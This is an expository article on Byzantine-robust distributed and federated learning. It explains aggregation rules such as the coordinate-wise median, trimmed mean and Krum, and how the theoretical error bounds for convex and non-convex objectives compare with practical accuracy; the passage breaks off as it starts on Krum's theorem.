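# Why convergence does not guarantee low error in Byzantine-robust non-convex learning

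## Distributed training with faulty workers

Distributed training uses many machines to fit one machine-learning model. A central server holds the model, and the other machines, called workers, hold the data. In each round, the workers compute small corrections to the model, which the server combines and applies. Large models need this because no single machine could finish the work in a reasonable time. Federated learning, a form of distributed training that Google researchers proposed for devices such as phones, is instead meant to keep the data where they are. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of several hospitals that may want a common model without showing one another their patients' records.

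A server in this position cannot easily check the corrections it receives. Recomputing them would defeat the purpose of sharing the work, and in the federated case the server does not have the data. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a model when some workers send false corrections and the server cannot easily check them. Its goal, according to the primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023), is to produce an accurate model despite the false corrections.

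### One round of training

Suppose there are $m$ workers with $n$ data points each, and that the model consists of $d$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $w$. A loss function $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on a data point $z$. Worker $i$ has its own average loss, $F_i(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \ell(w; z_{ij})$. In the algorithm that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, round $t$ runs like this:

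1. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to every worker.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient $g_i = \nabla F_i(w_t)$, the direction in which its own loss rises fastest, and returns it. A Byzantine worker returns whatever it likes.
3. The server turns the $m$ vectors into one with an aggregation rule $A$ and takes a step against it, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, A(g_1, \dots, g_m)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

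In ordinary systems, $A$ is the average. This is sensible when all workers are honest, because the average of many noisy gradients is usually closer to the true gradient than a single gradient is.

Workers usually save time by computing the gradient on a small random batch of their data, so two honest workers return different vectors even if they hold the same data. This noise makes the problem hard. Pinot and Gupta (2023) point out in their tutorial *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* that if all honest workers returned the same vector, the server could simply take a majority vote. With noise, no two vectors agree, and a false one can be hard to distinguish from the normal variation among honest ones.

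In federated learning, workers often return an updated model instead of a gradient. This makes no difference for the rules below, as Fang and colleagues note. After one local step, worker $i$'s model is $w_t - \eta g_i$, which is its gradient rescaled and shifted, and rescaling and shifting all the inputs to these rules rescales and shifts the output in the same way.

### What a Byzantine worker can do

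The term "Byzantine" comes from the "Byzantine generals" problem of Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which some participants in a distributed system may behave arbitrarily. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) assumes that Byzantine workers have access to all the data in the system, the server's program and the random numbers it draws. They can collude, and the set of Byzantine workers may change from one round to the next. They cannot tamper with the server, which is given an upper limit $f$ on their number.

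Few real attackers know this much. Fang and colleagues think the full-knowledge assumption has limited applicability in federated learning and use it to estimate the upper bound of the threat. The assumption is still useful because a guarantee against the worst case also covers every milder case, including accidental faults.

A hardware fault can make a worker produce a wrong result without any error signal, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, whose largest version ran on about 16,000 processors. It also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd (2026) injected faults into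 the matrix multiplications of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults behaved like harmless numerical noise, while others caused jumps in the loss or a lasting divergence of the parameters.

Every defence of the kind described here requires $f$ to be smaller than $m/2$. If half the workers report one vector and the other half report another, the server cannot determine from the messages which half is honest.

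### Why the average fails

If three honest workers send the scalar gradients 2, 3 and 4, their average is 3. An attacker who controls a fourth worker can change the average to −100 by sending −409, because (2 + 3 + 4 − 409)/4 = −100. To make the average any other number $U$, the attacker sends $4U - 9$.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Let the server use any weighted sum $\sum_i c_i g_i$ with non-zero weights. A single Byzantine worker, say the last, can make the result equal to any vector $U$ by sending

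$$g_m = \frac{1}{c_m}\Big(U - \sum_{i<m} c_i g_i\Big).$$

The server could avoid this by giving that worker zero weight, but it would first have to identify the faulty worker. Chen and colleagues add that averaging a random subset of the workers does not help either, because the attacker knows the server's random numbers.

The value −409 is easy to spot among 2, 3 and 4, but Yin and colleagues observe that Byzantine workers can also do significant damage with moderate values, which are hard to detect. So the server needs a rule that limits the influence of every vector, including the ones that look normal.

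### Four robust rules

The *coordinate-wise median* treats each of the $d$ coordinates separately and takes the middle value of the $m$ numbers there. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* also goes coordinate by coordinate: it drops the largest $\beta$ and the smallest $\beta$ of the numbers and averages the rest, with $\beta$ at least as large as $f$. (Yin and colleagues write $\beta$ for the fraction dropped at each end, Fang and colleagues for the count.)

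The *geometric median* works on whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them,

$$\operatorname{med}\{g_1,\dots,g_m\} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert y - g_i \rVert.$$

If the distances in this formula were squared, the solution would be the ordinary average, and a vector's pull on it would grow with its distance. Because the distances are not squared, every vector pulls equally hard, however far away it is. Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction $\alpha = f/m$ of the workers is Byzantine and the honest vectors all lie within a distance $r$ of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within $\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\,r$ of that gradient. The factor multiplying $r$ is about 2.7 when one worker in five is Byzantine and 6 when two in five are.

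*Krum*, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the vectors the workers sent. A simpler rule would pick the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. One sends an enormous vector, which pulls the average of all the vectors far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. Since the average minimizes the sum of squared distances, the server picks the second worker's vector. Krum avoids this by scoring each vector on the sum of squared distances to only its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and the server takes the vector with the lowest score. The rule requires $2f + 2 < m$. Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), for example, discards the $f$ furthest vectors, while the original discards $f+1$. A common extension, MultiKrum, averages several of the best-scoring vectors.

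Pinot and Gupta illustrate the two coordinate-wise rules with five workers, one of whom may be Byzantine, that send (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The sorted first coordinates are 1, 3, 3, 6, 8, so the median is 3, and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 1$ is (3 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4. The sorted second coordinates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, and both rules give 3.

Now suppose the fifth worker is Byzantine. The server should ideally recover the average of the four honest vectors, (3.25, 3.75). For Krum, $m-f-2 = 2$ and the five scores are 22, 28, 12, 18 and 42, so Krum selects the third vector. The right-hand column shows the results if the fifth worker sends (1000, −1000) instead.

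| Rule | Fifth worker sends (8, 1) | Fifth worker sends (1000, −1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (4.2, 3.2) | (202.6, −197) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 1$ | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Krum | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

The outputs of the three robust rules do not change when the false report becomes extreme, but none of them equals (3.25, 3.75). The fifth worker can also set the second coordinate of the trimmed mean to 3 by sending a very low value there, or to 4.33 by sending a very high one. This range is narrow, but the attacker can choose either end of it in every round.

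Bounded influence alone would be a poor standard. A server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack, as Yin and colleagues remark, and learns nothing. The output also has to be close to the right answer. A now common definition, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpen, compares the error with the spread of the honest vectors. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $m-f$ workers with average $\bar g_S$,

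$$\lVert A(g_1,\dots,g_m) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{m-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert g_i - \bar g_S\rVert^2 .$$

The condition covers every such set because the server does not know which one is honest. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(m-2f)$, which is 1/3 when one worker in five is Byzantine and 2 when two in five are. So in the worst case, some aggregation error is unavoidable whenever honest workers disagree, and it grows quickly as the share of Byzantine workers approaches half. A robust rule does not have to identify the Byzantine workers. Krum may well select a Byzantine vector, but that vector must then lie near honest ones.

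### The shape of the objective

All of this concerns a single round. The result of many slightly wrong steps depends on the objective $F$, the function of the parameters that training is meant to reduce. Its gradient $\nabla F(w)$ lists its $d$ slopes at $w$, $\partial F/\partial w_k$, one for each parameter.

An objective is *smooth* if its gradient cannot change abruptly. For some constant $L$ and all $w$ and $w'$,

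$$\lVert \nabla F(w) - \nabla F(w') \rVert \le L \lVert w - w' \rVert .$$

Without a condition like this, the gradient at one point could not be used to predict the loss a step away. Nearly every theorem in the field assumes it.

*Convexity* is a much stronger demand. The function must lie above each of its tangents,

$$F(w') \ge F(w) + \langle \nabla F(w),\, w' - w\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. *Strong convexity* adds a term to the right-hand side, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w'-w\rVert^2$ with $\lambda > 0$, so that the function curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. In one dimension $w^2$ is strongly convex, with $\lambda = 2$. The function $w^4$ is convex but too flat around zero to be strongly convex.

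A *stationary point* is a point $w$ where $\nabla F(w) = 0$, so gradient descent stops there. A *local minimum* is a point $w$ such that $F(w) \le F(w')$ for all $w'$ within some positive distance of $w$. If $F$ is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, because the tangent inequality reduces to $F(w') \ge F(w)$ for every $w'$ when $\nabla F(w) = 0$. The objectives of neural networks are generally not convex, so a stationary point may also be a saddle point, a maximum, or a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

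### Five quantities that are easily confused

A claim that training "worked" can mean any of the following. Here $w^*$ denotes the best parameters, $F$ the population loss and $N$ the number of data points that the honest workers hold.

| Quantity | Formula | What a value of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert$ | $w$ is a stationary point |
| Distance to the best parameters | $\lVert w - w^* \rVert$ | $w$ is the best model |
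| Training loss | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \ell(w; z_{ij})$ | The model fits the training data perfectly |
| Population loss | $\mathbb{E}_z[\ell(w; z)]$ | The model fits fresh data perfectly |
| Test error | Share of unseen examples it gets wrong | It classifies all those examples correctly |

The gradient norm measures the slope of the loss at one point, while the training loss and population loss are values of the loss on different data. For a fixed model, the training loss approaches the population loss as the training data grow, but a model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new examples.

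Loss and test error differ even on the same data. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.51 gives a correct classification and a loss of 0.67, while 0.49 gives a mistake and a loss of 0.71. Raising the probability from 0.51 to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01 but does not change the test error.

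Distance in parameter space is a particularly odd measure for neural networks, because very different parameters can perform equally well. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with faulty hardware and no attacker. They trained the same model on each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption, and on a healthy counterpart. Each machine trained a whole model by itself, so no aggregation rule was involved. During pre-training, each faulty machine's loss was almost identical to its healthy counterpart's, but their parameters drifted steadily apart.

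The same researchers fine-tuned a language model on a set of mathematics questions. The model trained on a faulty machine reached 36.8 per cent accuracy, and the one trained on a healthy machine reached 37.2 per cent. The two models disagreed on 42 per cent of the answers, but shuffling the training data differently produced even more disagreement.

Their measurements also give reason not to infer test error from the size of the gradient errors. In pre-training, the gradient error on the machine with the worst corruption never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the true gradient's norm. Its model, fine-tuned on a reading-comprehension task, scored 90.6 per cent, about the same as the healthy machine's. On another machine, whose gradient error in pre-training never exceeded 0.4 per cent, the loss jumped near the end of the same fine-tuning task, and the resulting model had zero accuracy. The gradient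 errors and the accuracies come from different training runs, so this is not a controlled comparison.

Someone who plans to use the model wants low test error, and cares about population loss only to the extent that it tracks test error. Fang and colleagues define the attacker's goal as high test error on examples of every kind, which makes the model unusable.

Researchers have proved bounds on several different quantities, often under the same name. Chen and colleagues bound the distance to the best parameters. Pinot and Gupta call an algorithm Byzantine-resilient if it brings the honest workers' training loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024), a Byzantine-robust algorithm only has to find an approximate stationary point of that loss. For any given theorem, the questions are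 which of the five quantities it bounds and whether that bound carries over to the others, especially test error.

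## Proofs that bound the error for convex objectives

Gradient descent uses only gradients, so a server that runs it with a robust aggregation rule can at best reach a point where the true gradient is small. Guaranteeing low error also requires proving that a small gradient implies a good model, which takes a few lines of algebra if the objective is convex.

### From a small gradient to a small error

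Let $w^*$ minimize $F$, let $w$ be the model that training produced, and write $g = \nabla F(w)$ for the gradient there and $r = \lVert w - w^* \rVert$ for the distance to the best model. If $F$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex, its value at $w^*$ lies above the tangent at $w$ by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$. Rearranged, this gives

$$F(w) - F(w^*) \;\le\; \langle g,\, w - w^*\rangle - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} r^2 \;\le\; \lVert g\rVert\, r - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} r^2 .$$

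The right-hand side contains the unknown distance $r$. As a function of $r$, however, it is a parabola that peaks at $r = \lVert g\rVert/\lambda$, so it can never exceed its value there:

$$F(w) - F(w^*) \le \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

To bound the distance, take the tangent at $w^*$ instead. The gradient is zero there, so $F(w) - F(w^*) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2} r^2$. Together with the first inequality this means $\lambda r^2 \le \lVert g\rVert\, r$, and hence

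$$\lVert w - w^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

If $F$ is convex but not strongly convex, $\lambda$ is zero and all that remains is

$$F(w) - F(w^*) \le \lVert g\rVert \cdot \lVert w - w^*\rVert .$$

This is a weaker statement, because the gradient no longer bounds the distance to the minimum. For $F(w) = w^2$, where $\lambda = 2$, both of the strongly convex bounds are exact. For $F(w) = w^4$, the gradient at $w = 0.1$ is 0.004 and the distance to the minimum is 25 times as large, a ratio that grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero. The excess loss at $w = 0.1$ is 0.0001, within the plain convex bound of 0.0004. A proof for the plain convex case therefore has to bound the distance in some other way.

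### From aggregation error to model error

Suppose the aggregation error never exceeds $\Delta$, whatever the Byzantine workers send. If the model stops moving, the aggregation rule's output is zero, so the true gradient has norm at most $\Delta$ and the model is within $\Delta/\lambda$ of the best one. But the attacker can send something different in every round, so the model may never stop moving.

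Yin and colleagues handle this by following the distance from round to round. Let $F$ be $L$-smooth and the step size $1/L$. A step along the exact gradient would shrink the distance to $w^*$ by a fixed factor, and the aggregation error can add at most $\Delta/L$:

$$r_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\Big) r_t + \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

Old errors shrink geometrically, and their sum never exceeds $2\Delta/\lambda$. For example, if $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, less than 1 per cent of the initial distance remains after 50 rounds, and the attacker can sustain an error of at most 0.2 indefinitely.

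In the plain convex case, the exact step is only guaranteed not to increase the distance, so the attacker may push the model $\Delta/L$ further away in every round. The proof therefore stops after $T = L r_0/\Delta$ rounds, when the distance is at most twice its initial value $r_0$. If the gradient norm fell below $\sqrt2\,\Delta$ in some earlier round, convexity bounds the excess loss in that round by $2\sqrt2\, r_0\Delta$. Otherwise, every round reduced the loss by enough to reach a similar level. The proof ends by showing that the loss cannot rise much again.

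### The theorems for the median and the trimmed mean

We still need to find $\Delta$. Yin and colleagues assume that all $nm$ data points are independent draws from one distribution. The parameters lie in a bounded convex set of diameter $D$, and the minimizer within that set must also be the overall minimizer. In the plain convex case, the set must also be large enough that the model never reaches its edge. The loss is smooth, with a constant $\hat L$ that combines the smoothness of the individual partial derivatives.

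The bound for the coordinate-wise median also requires that the gradient at a single data point have variance at most $V^2$ and that each of its coordinates have absolute skewness at most $S$, which limits how lopsided its distribution can be. The bound for the trimmed mean requires thinner tails. Each partial derivative must be sub-exponential with parameter $v$, roughly meaning that extreme values are no more common than under an exponential distribution. The trimmed fraction $\beta$ must also be at least $\alpha$. Under these assumptions, the following bounds hold with high probability.

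| Theorem | Rule | Objective | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median | Strongly convex | Distance to $w^*$ at most $2\Delta/\lambda$, plus a part that fades with each round |
| 2 | Median | Convex | Excess loss at most $16\, r_0 \Delta\,(1 + \Delta/2L)$ |
| 4 | Trimmed mean | Strongly convex | As Theorem 1, with $\Delta'$ |
| 5 | Trimmed mean | Convex | As Theorem 2, with $\Delta'$ |

The two aggregation errors are

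$$\Delta = O\!\left(C_\epsilon V\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{d\log(nm\hat L D)}{nm}} + \frac{S}{n}\Big)\right), \qquad
\Delta' = O\!\left(\frac{v d}{\epsilon}\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\Big)\sqrt{\log(nm\hat L D)}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. For the trimmed mean, $\beta$ may be at most $\frac12 - \epsilon$. The median theorems instead require

$$\alpha + \tau + 0.4748\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; \frac12 - \epsilon .$$

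This is condition (2) in the paper. Its dimension term $\tau$ satisfies $\tau^2 = d\log(1+nm\hat L D)/h$, where $h = (1-\alpha)m$ is the number of honest workers. The constant $C_\epsilon$ is about 4 for $\epsilon = 1/6$ and grows as the margin shrinks.

The $d\log(\cdot)$ term arises because the bound on the aggregation error has to hold at all parameters simultaneously. The workers reuse the same data in every round, so an attacker who has seen the data can steer the model towards parameters where the honest gradients happen to be misleading. The proof establishes the bound at every point of a fine grid over the parameter set, then uses smoothness to extend it to the parameters in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and its logarithm is $d\log(1+nm\hat L D)$.

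That argument does not use convexity. Yin and colleagues apply the same $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ to non-convex objectives in their Theorems 3 and 6, which bound only the gradient norm.

If one ignores everything except $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$, the error is of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

with an additional $1/n$ for the median. An average over $n$ data points has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so this is the typical error of one honest worker's gradient. Byzantine workers can hide within that spread, and they shift the result by about their share $\alpha$ of it. The second term is the ordinary sampling error with $nm$ data points, which would remain if everybody were honest. The $1/n$ arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. It is no larger than the second term once each worker has at least as many data points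 as there are workers.

The first term does not contain $m$, so adding workers does not reduce the error caused by Byzantine workers if their fraction stays the same, but adding data per worker does. With 100 workers, the two terms are equal when ten workers are Byzantine.

### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve on this rate. To prove it, Yin and colleagues use about the simplest strongly convex problem there is, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution by minimizing the expected squared distance to a random draw. Each worker is Byzantine with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. Any algorithm whatsoever then has a constant probability of an error of order

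$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{nm}} .$$

The first term is easiest to explain in one dimension. If two possible means differ by a small multiple of $\alpha/\sqrt n$, the bell curves that the honest workers' averages would follow in each case differ in a share of at most about $\alpha$ of the workers. The attacker controls that share, so the Byzantine workers can send values that make both cases look the same. The server then cannot tell which mean is correct, even with more computation or communication.

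The upper and lower bounds thus depend on $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$ in the same way. For the median, this requires $n$ to be at least of the order of $m$. The upper bounds improve on Chen and colleagues' rate for strongly convex losses, which has $\sqrt\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$, a factor ten times as large when one worker in a hundred is Byzantine.

The median and trimmed-mean bounds depend differently on $d$. The trimmed-mean bound contains $d$ as an explicit factor, while in the median bound part of the dependence comes through $V$. For a linear regression with features of $\pm1$, Yin and colleagues compute $V^2 = (d-1)\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2 + d\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so $V$ grows like $\sqrt d$. They acknowledge that their dependence on $d$ may not be the best possible.

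### The bounds at the size of MNIST

How much this matters depends on $d$, $m$, $n$ and $\alpha$. Logistic regression on MNIST is about as favourable a case as one meets in practice, because the model is small and the loss is convex. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The model has one weight per pixel and digit and one constant per digit, so $d = 7{,}850$. Dividing the images among $m = 100$ workers gives $n = 600$ images each, and we take $\alpha = 0.2$.

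Adding the same vector to the weights of all ten digits leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in those directions, so it is not strongly convex and Theorems 1 and 4 do not apply. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ would make it strongly convex but would also move the minimum. Theorem 2 requires only convexity, not strong convexity, but it also requires condition (2).

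The logarithm in that condition depends on $\hat L D$, which is hard to pin down. With $\hat L D = 1$ it is $\log 60{,}001 \approx 11$, and the dimension term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7850 \times 11}{100 \times 0.8}} \approx 33 .$$

Since $\alpha$ accounts for 0.2 of the permitted 0.5, the term would have to be below 0.3. The guess about the logarithm hardly matters, because the term would still be about 10 if the logarithm were 1 instead of 11. With 600 images per worker, the condition would require about 2.3 million workers and more than a billion images. With 100 workers, the condition fails even for a model with a single parameter, because the dimension term is then 0.37.

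The trimmed-mean theorems have no such condition, so Theorem 5 formally applies. But with $\beta = 0.2$ the central factor in $\Delta'$ is

$$7850\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{600}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{60{,}000}}\right) \approx 96 .$$

Whether 96 is large depends on the constants, which the paper's appendix gives. With these and the largest permitted $\epsilon$, 0.3, $\Delta'$ is about $3{,}700\,v$. The parameter $v$ must be at least the standard deviation of any partial derivative. If training starts from $w = 0$, where the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, the partial derivative with respect to a digit's constant term has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so $\Delta'$ is at least 1,100.

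By comparison, the server that always outputs zero has an aggregation error equal to the norm of the true gradient, which is always below 40 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The theorem's bound on the aggregation error is thus more than 25 times the error of a server that learns nothing. The inequality for convex functions bounds the untrained model's excess loss by $40\,r_0$, while Theorem 5's bound on the trained model's excess loss is at least $16 \times 1{,}100\; r_0$, over 400 times as much.

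The rules can still work well in practice. Yin and colleagues trained the same kind of model with 40 workers, including two Byzantine workers that replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$ but otherwise followed the procedure. Test accuracy was 76.8 per cent with averaging, 87.2 with the median and 86.9 with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0 for averaging without Byzantine workers. The dimension term in condition (2) would be about 48 in that experiment, so the median theorems do not explain the good results. The experiment also tested only one rather mild attack, and Fang and colleagues later did considerably more damage to logistic regression with attacks designed for these rules.

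The theorems show how the error scales. For instance, four times as much data per worker roughly halves the bound. They also show that no other algorithm can scale better in $\alpha$, $n$ and $m$. However, they don't give a usable figure for the error of a particular model of ordinary size.

### Better dependence on the dimension

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the poor dependence on $d$ to the aggregation rules. An attacker can shift each coordinate of a median or trimmed mean by a small amount $s$ without standing out in that coordinate. Over $d$ coordinates, these shifts add up to a vector of length $s\sqrt d$. The geometric median has a similar weakness.

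They remedy this with estimators from high-dimensional robust statistics. One of these, filtering, finds the direction in which the workers' vectors spread out most. If the spread is greater than noise among honest workers could explain, it removes or down-weights the vectors furthest out in that direction, and repeats. This exposes shifts that look harmless in each coordinate but add up along one direction.

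The paper compares rates for the distance to $w^*$ when losses are strongly convex, assuming only that the gradient's variance in any single direction is at most $\sigma^2$. The last column evaluates these rates for the MNIST example. It again uses 11 for the logarithm that contains $nm$, and it omits $\sigma$, $\lambda$ and the unstated constants.

| Rule | Rate | MNIST example |
|---|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | $\sqrt{\alpha d/n + d^2/(nm)}$, up to logarithms | 32 |
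| Filtering, tuned for dimension | $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d(\log d + \log(1+nmDL))/(nm)}$ | 1.6 |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{\alpha/n + d/(nm)}$ | 0.36 |

This is a real improvement. The Byzantine part of the lower bound, $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, is only 0.02 here. (It has $\sqrt\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$ because Zhu and colleagues assume less about the tails.) Nearly all of the 0.36 comes from the difficulty of fitting 7,850 parameters to 60,000 examples, which would exist without any attacker. But filtering takes much more computation. Its basic version needs on the order of $\alpha m^2 d^3$ operations per round, about $10^{15}$ in this example, while a coordinate-wise rule needs on the order of $md$, fewer than a million. Zhu and colleagues point to faster solvers that could close most of that gap.

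Another way to reduce the role of $d$ is to assume that most parameters of the best model are exactly zero. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited*, study sparse regression and support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, in which only $s$ of the $d$ parameters matter. The server has data of its own here. It fits the model to them with a penalty that favours zeros, and uses the trimmed mean or median of the workers' gradients as a correction. For regression with the trimmed mean, the distance to the best parameters eventually falls to the order of

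$$\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{nm}} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{n}} .$$

Earlier work on the same algorithm had an error that grew like $\sqrt d$. With a million parameters ($d$), of which 100 are non-zero ($s$), $\sqrt{s \log d}$ is about 37 and $\sqrt d$ is 1,000. However, the theorem assumes that training starts from a sparse model already close to the best one. The paper also lists strong convexity and the related eigenvalue conditions among the assumptions that may be too restrictive in applications.

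A sequel covers the multi-class logistic regression of the MNIST example. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, obtain a bound proportional to $K^{5/2}\sqrt{s\log(Kd)}$ for $K$ classes, where $d$ now counts only the features and $s$ the relevant ones per class. Their theorem requires $n$ to be at least of the order of

$$(\log d)^6 K^{12} s^4 \log(Kd)\, m .$$

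For ten digits, 784 pixels and 100 workers, this is about $8\times10^{19}$ data points per worker, even if a single pixel per digit were enough. The unstated constant would have to be extraordinarily small to offset this. The newer result improves the rate in $d$ but is just as uninformative at this size, this time mainly because of the number of classes.

### Workers with different data

All the statistical rates above assume that every worker draws its data from the same distribution. Hospitals with different patients and phones with different owners violate this assumption. When the distributions differ, some error remains however much data the workers have.

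Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, measure heterogeneity with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $H$ is the set of honest workers and $F_H$ their average loss, they assume for every $w$ that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

For an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the squared aggregation error is then at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2 \lVert\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2$, by direct substitution into the definition of robustness. This turns Byzantine training into gradient descent with somewhat wrong gradients, a problem for which theorems already exist. For strongly convex $F_H$ and $\kappa B^2 < 1$, one of them shows that the excess loss falls geometrically towards a level of at most

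$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{\lambda(1-\kappa B^2)} .$$

A matching lower bound, which Gaucher and colleagues take from earlier work, states that for any algorithm there are quadratic losses on which the excess loss is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{8\lambda}\cdot\frac{f}{m-(2+B^2)f}.$$

When $B = 0$ and one in five workers is Byzantine, this equals $G^2/(24\lambda)$. When $B^2 = 3$, the denominator is zero at the same share, so heterogeneity can lower the tolerable share of Byzantine workers from a half to a fifth. The server cannot distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest one with unusual data. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also attributes the non-vanishing error to differences between the workers' data.

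These two bounds concern the honest workers' training loss, and $n$ does not appear in them. Extending them to fresh data would require a separate argument about generalization.

### A Byzantine majority

Recent proofs of low error for other kinds of Byzantine-robust training still rely on strong convexity. *RESIST* (2025), for example, assumes it to prove a statistical rate for workers that train without a central server. Depending on the impact of the attack, the rate lies between $1/\sqrt{nm}$, as if the workers had pooled all their data, and $1/\sqrt n$, as if each had learned alone.

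*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) goes further and allows most workers to be Byzantine. Some earlier methods cope with a Byzantine majority by giving the server a small verified dataset. Without such data, the server cannot guarantee a single reliable model, so in LiD-FL it keeps a list of $q$ models, at least one of which should be good. In each round, the server sends a random model from the list to a random worker and adds the model that the worker returns to the list. Each worker then votes for the listed model that does best on its own validation data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

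Suppose 40 per cent of the workers are honest and $q = 2$. After the addition there are three candidates, and the one with the fewest votes has at most a third of the total. If the honest workers agree on the best model, it gets at least 40 per cent of the votes and is kept. Progress is slow, since a round is certain to help only if the server chooses both the best model and an honest worker, which happens with probability 0.2 here.

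Let $\gamma$ be the honest share, $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of the honest workers' gradient noise, and $\eta$ the accuracy with which they can estimate a model's loss. For strongly convex and smooth losses and data from one distribution, the theorem says that the best model on the list approaches an expected excess training loss of roughly

$$\frac{q\,(4\eta L + \sigma^2)}{2\lambda\gamma}.$$

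More rounds do not reduce this remainder, and the probability that the guarantee holds falls with each round. Each worker must also work out for itself which model on the list to use.

The experiments also test LiD-FL on a convolutional neural network, whose loss is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it. With 35 workers, 60 per cent of them Byzantine, the researchers classified handwritten characters from 62 classes under six attacks. The best model on the list had an accuracy of at least 55 per cent with logistic regression and at least 71 per cent with the neural network, so accuracy was higher where LiD-FL has no proof. The average, a norm-bounded average, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all dropped to 2 per cent or less under at least one attack. The comparison somewhat favours LiD-FL, because nobody claims that those rules withstand a Byzantine majority, and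 against random noise the norm-bounded average did better on the neural network, with 78 per cent against 71. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee for non-convex objectives to future research.

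## Proofs that the gradient becomes small for non-convex objectives

Finding the global minimum of a non-convex objective is intractable in general. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, give this as their reason for seeking only an approximate stationary point, and most theorists in the field have made the same choice. The resulting theorems bound the gradient norm, but they differ in what they assume about the honest workers, how small the gradient becomes, and which of the models produced during training has the small gradient.

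### Krum's theorem

Blanchard and colleagues proved an early result of this kind for Krum in 2017. It relies on a property they call $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience, where $\alpha$ is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. We write $\varphi$ for this angle because $\alpha$ already stands for the Byzantine fraction here.

Let $g$ be the true gradient, and let the honest workers send independent random vectors with mean $g$. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, restate the definition as two conditions on the rule's output $A$, which must hold whatever the $f$ Byzantine workers send:

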